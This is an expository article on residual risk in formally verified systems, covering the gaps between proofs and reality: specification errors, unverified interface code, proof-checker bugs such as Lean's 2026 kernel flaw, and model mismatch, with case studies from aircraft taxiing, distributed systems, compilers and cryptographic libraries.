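# Residual Risk and Over-Reliance on Formal Verification and Interpretability Guarantees

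## Guarantees, assumptions and residual risk

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that a model of a system has a stated property. Interpretability covers methods for finding out what a trained model, such as a neural network, computes internally and why it gives its outputs. Results of both kinds serve as evidence that a system is safe to use, in fields from aviation and medicine to cryptography and advanced AI, but they hold only under assumptions. For example, a proof about an aircraft is a proof about a mathematical description of it, and people have to judge separately whether the description fits the real aircraft. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the protective and assurance work, including risk that nobody has recognised. Over-reliance is trusting a system, or evidence about it, more than its reliability or scope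 warrants.

### The taxiing aircraft

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft that uses a camera on its right wing to follow a painted centreline on the ground. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the centreline). A controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. The paper counts it as a failure if either error is too large.

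Boeing built an experimental system of this kind, TaxiNet, for a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. The company's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) turned this requirement into a formal specification. Other groups have studied other networks for the same task, and studies often use a simulated runway instead of a taxiway. A result about one of these networks does not carry over to the others.

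The obvious property to prove is that the aircraft never strays more than a set distance from the centreline. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) proved such a claim for a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second. From a large region of starting positions, the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres either side of the centreline, and settles near the middle within 16 seconds.

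That proof does not show which parts of the image the network relies on. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) identified the pixels that determine the position estimate of a taxiing network they had trained themselves. These were mostly on the centreline, as one would hope. In some images an apparently empty patch at the bottom middle also mattered, which they attribute to the network's need to take account of where the line is absent as well as where it is present.

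### Model, specification, verifier, proof

A **model** is the mathematical stand-in for the system. The one that Katz and colleagues used has three parts. Two equations describe the motion: at each time step Δt the cross-track position p and the heading error θ change by

p ← p + vΔt sin θ  and  θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed, L the distance between front and back wheels (5 metres) and φ the steering angle. A fixed rule, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, sets the steering from the network's estimates of p and θ. The third part replaces the camera, because nobody can write down an equation for every image that looks like a runway. Katz and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to produce a plausible image for any given position and heading. Two further inputs let the picture vary, for instance in how much of a centreline dash is visible. With the generator feeding the original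 network, the whole chain has four numbers as input instead of an image.

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems using Composition and Unrolling*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) made the proof tractable by simplifying the problem in two ways. They reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to 8 × 16 in greyscale, and they replaced the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

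A **specification** is the exact statement of the property to be proved and the conditions under which it should hold. Fremont and colleagues wrote Boeing's requirement as □(CTE ≤ 1.5), where CTE is the cross-track error and the box means "at every moment". For runs that start well off the line, they used a weaker version, in which the aircraft has ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and must then stay there. Katz and colleagues required only that the aircraft remain within 10 metres, and a proof of that does not show whether the 1.5-metre requirement is met. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report of a contest between verification tools, includes the taxiing controller as a benchmark, but its specification requires the network's output to stay within a margin of a simpler, piecewise linear approximation. This property has no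 direct bearing on safety, and proving it does not show whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

In the taxiing proof, Katz and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the **verifier** (the program that does the reasoning) computed the smallest and largest steering angles possible within it, and the motion equations then gave every cell that the aircraft might occupy next. Write F(c) = 1 if the aircraft might leave the runway from cell c, and F(c) = 0 otherwise. Cells beyond the edge have F = 1 by definition, and every other cell takes the largest value of F among the cells reachable from it. The calculation may include cells the aircraft cannot reach but does not miss any that it can, so F(c) = 0 guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway, while F(c) = 1 means only that the analysis was inconclusive. F was 0 for most of the runway.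 The inconclusive cells on the runway lie near the edges with the nose pointing outwards. Katz and colleagues think that the aircraft probably does run off from these cells, but their calculation does not establish it.

*BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) defines a **proof** in computer security as a mechanised and logically sound deduction about a formal model of the system. A proof means what people take it to mean only if its **trusted computing base** is correct: the specification, the verifier, the code that joins the two networks and the computer that ran it all. For a working aircraft, the base would also include the software and hardware that execute the network on board. The verification boundary separates what has been proved from this trusted base.

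### Interpretability and the safety case

Some interpretability methods examine the activity inside a network, while the pixel study examines how the output depends on the input. Wu and colleagues went through the image one pixel at a time. For each pixel, they used a verifier to check whether it and all the pixels already set aside could change by up to 5%, with every other pixel fixed, without moving the position estimate beyond a chosen tolerance. If so, they added the pixel to the irrelevant set; otherwise it became part of the explanation. This case is unusual because most explanation methods come with no theorem. Any explanation also raises the question of faithfulness, or how closely it matches the computation that produced the output. Another question is coverage, or how much of the behaviour anyone examined, and here each explanation concerns only one image.

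A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For the aircraft, the top claim might be that it can taxi without a pilot's help at one named airport, in daylight and dry weather. The supporting evidence would include the proof, the pixel study, simulator runs and field trials, with reasons why together they justify the claim. An argument leg is a line of evidence and reasoning that supports a claim separately from the others. The proof can be one leg but not the entire case, because someone still has to argue that the theorem's conditions hold at that airport.

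### From the model to the aircraft

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of research on computer-controlled physical systems, set out what that argument has to supply. They separate two claims that the word "guarantee" tends to blur. An abstract guarantee, Ĝ, is a property of a model and of the data and other materials that went into it. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of the real system in its real surroundings, and observation could show it to be false. An assumption, A, concerns the pairing of the two. Their formula is

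(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G),

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and u stands for the whole combination (w, e, m, x). In words: if the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| w | the real system | one particular Cessna, with its camera, tyres and computer |
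| e | the conditions of use | the light, weather, paint and tyre marks on the day |
| m | the model | the motion equations, the steering rule and the joined networks |
| x | materials from the design stage | the 10,000 simulator images used to train the generator |
| Ĝ | abstract guarantee | in the model, from any cell with F = 0, p stays between −10 and 10 metres |
| A | assumption | the generator can produce, nearly enough, every image the camera will deliver, and the wheels obey the equations |
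| G | operational guarantee | this aircraft, started from such a position, stays on this runway |

Mathematics can settle the first line of the argument, Ĝ, but not A, because A refers to a real camera. Katz and colleagues measured how far each of their training images was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This is sensible evidence, but both sets of images come from the same flight simulator. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since built a generator that reproduces unseen simulator frames more closely than the one in the 2021 proof, which makes A more believable but does not prove it. They state that their guarantees hold for the system with the generator in it, that they measure the generator's fidelity by experiment, and that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera.

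### When an assumption is false

Suppose the Cessna taxis on a clear afternoon and its own shadow falls across the camera's view. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on a single 200-metre stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day to future work, so it may well be unable to produce such an image. If so, A is false. The theorem is still true, because it covers only images that the generator can produce, but it no longer supports G.

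Murray and van Oorschot illustrate this with row-hammer, an attack in which rapid access to one row of computer memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. Proofs about secure software tend to rest on a model in which a memory cell changes only when something writes to it, but row-hammer shows that real memory can behave otherwise. A successful attack on a formally verified system would refute the separate claim that the real system is secure. It would not refute the proof, because the proof is a deduction about the model, and no observation of the world can refute a sound deduction.

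A false assumption does not by itself mean that a system is unsafe. When A fails, the formula gives no information about G, so G may still be true and the aircraft may still stay on the runway. Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold, which could suggest that G must be false whenever A is. But their formula makes A sufficient for the step from model to reality, and A is necessary only to the argument for G.

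In simulator tests of TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues found that tracking fluctuated strongly on cloudless afternoons, and that the fluctuations disappeared when they turned off shadows. TaxiNet also did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off where another runway crossed and obscured the markings. But over about 4,000 runs with varied weather, times of day and starting positions, the aircraft left the runway in only 9.1%. It stayed on the runway in the rest, even though no proof covered those runs.

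Other mismatches are harmless because the property being proved does not depend on them. Murray and van Oorschot examine a proof that programs on a certain ARM processor cannot leak information to one another. The manufacturer's manual leaves the result of some instructions undefined, and the formal model almost certainly treats those cases differently from any real chip. They judge that this probably does not undermine the isolation proof, but the same discrepancy would invalidate a proof that one of those instructions always returns the same value. A model therefore has to match reality in the respects that the specification depends on. For the taxiing aircraft, a generator that draws grass badly may matter much less than one that cannot draw a shadow.

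### Residual risk and its neighbours

Residual risk has a settled meaning in engineering standards. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and residual risk as the risk remaining after risk control measures are in place (ISO, 2019). This wording does not exclude dangers that nobody has thought of, but the procedure starts with a manufacturer identifying hazards and estimating the risk from each, so an unidentified hazard never enters the estimate. A proof can lead to the same omission, because it covers only the failures its model can represent. In its wider sense, residual risk therefore includes all risk, recognised or not, that remains after all protective and assurance measures. In the aircraft example, this includes the risk from the shadow even before anyone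 had noticed it.

Uncertainty, unlike risk, is a state of knowledge. If engineers spent a month recording real camera images, they would be much less uncertain about how often the network misjudges the aircraft's position, but the aircraft would run off the runway exactly as often as before. To change the risk, they would have to change the system. When Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on more varied images, their best general-purpose version left the runway in 0.6% of simulated runs.

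Accepted risk is the outcome of a decision. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not fix the level, so two manufacturers could face the same residual risk and decide differently. According to *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, a manufacturer that cannot judge the overall residual risk acceptable must add controls, modify the device or narrow its intended use. If these measures are not enough, it must abandon development. If the device goes ahead, the manufacturer must tell users about any significant residual risk.

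Over-reliance is an error of judgement, whereas residual risk is a property of the system in use, whatever anyone believes about it. A ground controller who takes "formally verified" to mean that the aircraft cannot leave the runway is over-relying on the proof, even if the aircraft never leaves the runway. Over-reliance can also increase the residual risk. For example, a pilot who stops watching the centreline because of the proof removes one of the protections.

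### Where error can remain

Error can remain in four places after a successful proof. One is the specification. The formula □(CTE ≤ 1.5) expresses Boeing's requirement only if CTE is the size of the offset. If a programmer used a signed offset instead, positive on one side of the line and negative on the other, as p is in the taxiing model, an aircraft twenty metres off on the negative side would satisfy the formula, and the proof would still succeed.

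Residual risk also comes from the parts of a system that a proof assumes work correctly. Wu and colleagues prove that their explanations are correct provided that the verifier is sound, meaning that it returns "true" only when the property really holds. A bug in the verifier could produce a false guarantee with no visible sign of error. Computer arithmetic also rounds its results, so Akinwande and colleagues recompute apparent failures at higher precision before counting them.

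The assumptions, A, must also match reality. Murray and van Oorschot cite with approval the view that a formal guarantee is valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. This helps a reviewer who trusts the taxiing proof, who can stop simulating starting positions one by one and spend the time examining the effects of shadows and tyre marks.

Finally, even specialists can read too much into their own results. Wu and colleagues' theorem does not support what they suggest from the 5% figure in their taxiing study, that a modest disturbance, such as a change of brightness with the weather, would leave the position estimate within tolerance and taxiing uncompromised. The theorem allows changes only to the irrelevant pixels and holds the explanation pixels fixed, whereas a change in the weather would brighten or darken the centreline too. Where an explanation is minimal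 in their sense, some change of no more than 5% to the irrelevant pixels and just one explanation pixel is enough to push the estimate out of tolerance, though weather might never produce that change.

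## Errors in specifications, surrounding code and proof checkers

Nobody verifies an entire working system, so every verified system has a verification boundary between what has been proved and what is taken on trust. Even if engineers had proved everything they wanted to know about the taxiing aircraft's neural network and steering rule, the program that copies each camera frame into the network would still lie outside the boundary. If that program delivered every frame two seconds late, the aircraft would steer by an old picture even though all the theorems remained true.

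A proof does not cover the specification or the verifier either. Several groups have looked for errors in the specifications of real software, in the unverified code that exchanges data with verified code, and in the checking tools.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even when messages are lost and machines crash. IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol and Verdi uses Raft to make a group of servers look like a single server to users. Chapar is a data store with a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, under which anyone who can see the effect of an event can also see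 its cause.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in a search that lasted more than eight months. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the systems under a fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates awkward conditions such as duplicated packets and interrupted disk writes.

| Where the bug lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
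| Interface layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The interface layer, or "shim layer", is the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system. Five of its 11 bugs concerned communication, three concerned disk operations and three concerned resource limits such as packet size. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components, and the researchers found no bugs in its interface layer.

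None of the 16 bugs was a protocol mistake, although the researchers had specifically looked for those. To see whether such mistakes occur in ordinary software, they sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and far more users to report bugs. But the protocol bugs in all four systems suggest that careful programming and long use are not enough to get a protocol right.

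### How a duplicated packet defeated a proof

One of the Chapar bugs shows how a correct proof and a wrong result can coexist. Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a network protocol that may lose, repeat or reorder packets. Fonseca and colleagues built the following test, with each client connected to a different server:

1. Client A sets an entry to "NA" and then changes it to "Request".
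2. Client B reads "Request" and writes "Reply" into a second entry.
3. The network delivers another copy of the packet that carried A's original "NA".
4. Client C's server checks whether it has already applied every update that this packet depends on. It has, so it applies the old update again, and the entry goes back to "NA".
5. Client C reads "Reply" in the second entry and "NA" in the first.

Client C sees the reply without the request, which causal consistency should prevent. The check in step 4 is good enough on a network that delivers each packet once, and the published algorithms behind Chapar assume a reliable network. Because UDP is not reliable, the operational guarantee failed even though the abstract guarantee held.

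Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties stated in their model. They were right about the theorem, but it did not protect client C. They also suggested several fixes, including no longer using UDP.

One bug in Verdi falls less clearly outside the verified part of the system. When a server has been offline, the leading server lists the log entries it missed, using a function that Verdi's tools generate from verified code. The function calls itself once per entry, so when a returning server had missed more than 500,000 entries, the leader ran out of stack memory (the space a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls) and crashed. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the interface bugs because the proof did not deal with memory, but the crash happened in code that had a proof. Whether a proof rules out a bug therefore depends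 on which properties it covers, as well as which files.

### Specifications that allow too much

A client that gets no answer from a server will usually send its request again. The server then has to recognise the repeat, or it might, for example, credit the same payment twice. IronFleet's servers did recognise repeats, but its specification did not require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification.

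IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap and had already known about it, but they did not consider it a bug. As they understood the property they had set out to prove, it did not include handling each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues respond that applications generally expect this of such a library. Whoever is right about the definition, the proof would not have protected users who expected it.

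Chapar's specification error was simpler. In an example program, a client that sees the notice "Uploaded" should also be able to see the new photo, but the programmer's assertion tested the notice again instead of the photo. The assertion could never fail, even if the photo was missing.

Neither error made a server behave incorrectly, so ordinary testing of the servers would not have exposed them. Fonseca and colleagues propose breaking the program on purpose and checking whether verification then fails. They wrote a tool that disables pieces of code at random, and it rediscovered the seven-line change after an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function it targeted. They also proved that the specification let a counter reach any value after a single operation. Engineers could test the taxiing aircraft's specification in the same way, by replacing the steering rule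 with one that holds the aircraft five metres off the line. If the proof still succeeded, the specification would be too loose for Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement.

Better proof checking cannot remove this kind of error, as *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) showed with a deliberately fake version of Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The fake version, written for the widely used proof assistant Lean, replaced the exact equality with a subtraction whose result had to be zero. Subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 minus 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the fake version for every even number from 6 upwards. Six separate proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement it proved was true, even though that statement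 was not Goldbach's conjecture. A follow-up check of 999,998 even numbers found that 3 and 3 were a real solution for only one of them.

The trick is easy to spot in one line but much harder in a long machine-written file. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. It recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before treating it as evidence, and notes that nobody had yet systematically tested the code for many of these papers.

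### The processor state that seL4's model left out

A specification can match its writers' intentions exactly and still omit part of the machine. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's memory and processor time. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, its developers completed a proof that the kernel can stop programs in separate partitions from passing information to each other without permission. The proof covered storage channels, in which one program changes part of the machine's state and another reads the change, but it did not cover timing channels.

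According to Murray and van Oorschot, the developers had warned in print that the theorem might miss a channel through state that the kernel itself never reads. Their example was a careless move to a new processor with extra registers. Within a month of the developers writing this, Anna Lyons discovered such a channel on the ARMv6 processor for which they had done the proof.

ARM processors keep a marker that helps programs update shared memory safely. One instruction sets the marker, and a later store instruction succeeds only if the marker is still set. seL4 did not clear the marker when switching between partitions. A program could conceivably leave it set or unset, and a program in another partition could detect which by trying a store. The kernel did not use the marker, so the model left it out and the theorem did not cover it.

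The developers responded with a further proof. To check whether the kernel failed to clear anything else, they proved what user programs can observe, using a detailed model of the ARM instruction set that other researchers had checked against real chips. Murray and van Oorschot concede that a manual audit might have been enough, but the proof gave more confidence that nothing was missing. The guarantee now also depends on the instruction-set model, which can have omissions of its own.

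### Testing around the proof: CompCert and lean-zip

The fairest comparison between verified and ordinary code comes from compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. CompCert is a C compiler whose optimising stages have machine-checked proofs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside conventional compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares their results. If two results differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

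In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tried, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They found six mistranslation bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and was unverified at the time. In one case, the compiler treated −1 as greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number that has to fit into 16 bits. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject oversized numbers, and it did.

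Csmith mainly targeted the middle of a compiler, where most optimisation happens. Yang and colleagues found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had revealed no mistranslation at all in CompCert's development version. Every compiler received the same tests, so this is stronger evidence for the value of proof than the distributed-systems study gives. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proofs to cover some of that code.

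A test from April 2026 had a similar outcome on software that AI had both written and proved. Ten AI agents had produced lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. One of its main theorems is

decompress(compress(data)) = data, for any data smaller than one gigabyte.

This alone would also be true of two functions that left the data unchanged, but lean-zip also has proofs about the compression format and the checksum. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes removing the theorems and documentation to hide from the AI model Claude that the code was verified, and then having Claude attack it. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs and found no memory error in the verified code.

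They did find two bugs outside it. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program requested a block of memory close to the largest possible size, the runtime added a few bytes for its own records and the total wrapped round to a small number. The program then received a tiny block and could write far past its end. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that date. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. It used the size stated in an archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make it request more memory than the computer had and crash.

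The absence of memory errors is weaker evidence for the value of the theorems than it looks. Lean's design prevents most such errors in all programs, even unverified ones, and the unverified archive reader did not corrupt memory through its own code either. Fuzzing also mainly finds crashes, whereas the theorem is about whether the right data comes back. The test supports writing software in a language like Lean, and the two bugs show what kinds of errors that approach did not prevent.

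### The libcrux dispute

Cryptographic libraries are among the most widely used verified software. In 2026, one of them, libcrux, became the subject of a public dispute between Cryspen, the company that develops it, and a critic, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software. Some versions of the posts in the dispute call Cryspen "CE Labs". Both sides had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cryspen sells high-assurance software and Symbolic Software sells security audits.

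In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux generated different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The cause was an unverified substitute for an instruction that some processors lack. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), posted on 5 February, described this fault and four new ones, and the firm added a fifth new one in March. The post attacked Cryspen for advertising "the highest level of assurance".

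Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that verified libraries still have bugs, that not all of libcrux was verified, and that its guarantees extend only to the verified modules. Even for those, users have to trust the compiler, the verification tools and the system libraries. He acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified code, one of them his own, and wrote that nobody had so far found any in the verified code.

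Kobeissi replied the same day with three. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) sets them out in detail, and the simplest concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them by the rule

Decompress(y) = ⌊(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Cryspen's specification had 1664 in place of 2^(d−1), a constant that belongs to the compression rule. With d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gave 832. (The post exaggerates slightly in calling the formula wrong for every input. With d = 11, zero still expands to zero.) Another error left out a conversion step in the encryption specification, and the last was a lemma according to which any 12-bit number fits into a single bit.

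In all three cases, the program that users run was correct. The cases therefore don't contradict Bhargavan's statement if "verified code" means the executable program. But a correct program cannot match an incorrect specification, so a verifier that compared the two would have reported a failure. The build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs unchecked, so it never made the comparison. Cryspen's documentation nevertheless listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

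Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Kobeissi found that the default settings skip the slowest modules and that no automated job in the repository enables the full check. Kobeissi quotes the build files, so his account of these modules is better documented.

The number of vulnerabilities depends on the date and scope of the count. *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reported eleven on 7 March, and *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reported sixteen across six of Cryspen's projects on 7 April. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), submitted on 5 February and revised sixteen times by 25 June, describes thirteen in libcrux and its companion hpke-rs, eleven of them new.

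Nine of the thirteen errors are in unverified code, including the ones that are serious for users. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would reuse numbers that must never repeat if the encryption is to stay secure. In a third, a verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the unverified code around it then crashed. The other four errors, in specifications and proofs, are the three from February and a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a signature standard. The wrong specification undermines proofs about the ML-DSA version for certain Intel processors.

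Bhargavan himself reports errors in the same places in HACL*, an older library that he helped to write. It has 245,000 lines of verified source, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Another 1,800 lines of C are unverified. In nine years of use, its developers found two errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the unverified C.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how systematically they documented what was verified, whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change, and how clearly they told users about the scope of verification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes similar good practice in Microsoft's library SymCrypt. The team marks the verification boundary in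 the source code and tests its models of processor instructions against real hardware. It leaves the interface to C programs unverified and states this openly.

Kobeissi's later paper *Verification Facade* (2026) examines the tool that translates libcrux's source code into a form the verifier can read. It reports that the translation can lose behaviour that matters for security, so a proof can succeed even though the original program has a flaw.

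### When the checking tools are wrong

The tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet were in how verification results were reported, not in the logic. A build program called the verifier on each file and read the number of errors from its output. When the prover (the component that does the reasoning) crashed, the verifier reported zero errors, followed by a separate message about the crash. The build program stopped reading after the zero, so when the prover crashed it would have passed any program, including one that asserted something false. The crash was easy to trigger because IronFleet's download combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which prevented the prover from starting. A separate bug reported the files as verified if a user interrupted the verifier halfway.

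Proof assistants such as Lean confine this danger to the kernel, a small program that checks every step of a finished proof. A correct kernel will reject a bad proof, whatever went wrong in the search for it. But kernels can have bugs too, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

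On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes that the kernel failed to check certain parts of one complicated kind of definition. An earlier stage catches the error in ordinary Lean files, but a program that passed definitions straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

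Nanoda performed the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but it had a different bug. Someone else had reported that bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week earlier, but Kumar's test used the old version. The same false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

Experts disagree about the lesson. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that kernels like Lean's contain too much, and says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura replies, in effect, that the second checker still helped, because a false proof now had to exploit two unrelated bugs. Lean's release notes give him some support, listing other kernel bugs that the checker nanoda would have protected users from. But a second checker adds little if it shares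 the first one's faults. Another Lean checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design.

The consequences could reach beyond mathematics. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, points out that certification schemes for avionics and high-security products accept formal proofs as evidence. Anyone who had used an affected version of Lean for certification would have to recheck the proofs.

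A Lean fault from September 2026 sounds similar but was less serious. The security firm Trail of Bits found that, for extremely large inputs, the logical definition of one of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave a different answer from its compiled form. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the firm used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem, whose real proof took mathematicians more than 350 years. The trick works only if the proof uses an optional shortcut, in which Lean runs compiled code and trusts the result. The shortcut adds an axiom that the compiler is correct. That axiom was false in this case, but the kernel correctly checked the proof that relied on it.

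Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the practical difference between the two cases is whether that list reveals the problem. For the false proof of Fermat's theorem, the list shows the extra axiom, so a user who follows Lean's published advice would notice it. The list did not reveal the July fault: when Brossard used that fault to build a proof that 0 = 1, Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

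Lean's developers have since strengthened the checking. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reported a new command that rechecks a whole project in isolation and a stricter setting that runs four additional kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. Because the compiler might still introduce errors, the team also produced a version in Rust. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so some trust in that kernel is still needed, but a mistake would now have to get past more checks than in July.

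### Why errors gather at the boundary

In each of these cases, the proofs seem to have removed the errors they addressed. Researchers found bugs at the edges even though they were looking more at what the proofs covered. Fonseca and colleagues looked for protocol bugs in particular, and Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to test the compiler stages that CompCert's proofs covered. Both found many errors there in unverified software and none in the verified equivalents.

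Fonseca and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary component fails if a programmer makes one mistake, while a verified component can violate a proved property only if there are two. One must be in the program, and the other, in the specification or the verifier, must hide it. IronFleet's specification would have hidden a failure to recognise repeated requests, but the programmers had not made that mistake. This protection does not extend to code outside the verified boundary, or to aspects of verified code that the specification leaves out, such as Verdi's use of stack memory.

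The evidence is limited because it comes from a few projects, most of them by expert teams, and nobody can count the undiscovered bugs. Even a few errors can still do harm, since a fault in a few lines of interface code can bring down a server as surely as a fault in the protocol.

But the parts where errors concentrate are small enough to examine closely. In the distributed systems, the specifications, interface code and auxiliary tools that contained the bugs were typically a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts alone and detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests missed the exhausted stack, the interrupted verifier and the assertion that could never fail.

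## Mismatch between the verified model and the physical system

Model mismatch is any difference between the analysed model and the deployed system or its surroundings that can affect the guaranteed property. People can in principle find and correct every error in the specifications, interface code and proof checkers they write. But a proof about a physical system also needs a description of, for example, a tyre, a shadow or a pilot, which has no source code to check, and that description always leaves something out.

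### Where mismatches enter

Engineers can sort mismatches by which part of the model is wrong, such as the equations of motion. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified a small self-driving racing car using equations that leave out sideways slip. That is reasonable at the 2.4 metres per second at which they ran the car, but such equations fit well only below about 5 metres per second, and the car can reach about 18 metres per second (40 miles per hour).

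Sensing and perception cover both the sensor and the software that interprets its readings. The aircraft's shadow on the taxiway belongs in this category, even though the sun causes it, because the equations of motion remain correct and the model that stands in for the camera fails.

Models usually simplify the behaviour of other agents in the system's surroundings. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, assuming that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed and that the system's own aircraft follows every instruction exactly and at once. Where a person carries out the instructions, the second assumption is about human behaviour, and Bak and Tran point out that a real system would have to tolerate pilot delay.

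Arithmetic is a less obvious source of mismatch. Most proofs about neural networks use exact real numbers, whereas computers round after almost every operation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find images that a network misclassified although a verifier had ruled that out. Timing can also cause a mismatch. In the taxiing benchmark, as Akinwande and colleagues describe it, the controller updates the steering angle once a second. A computer that sometimes took two seconds to do this would not match the model.

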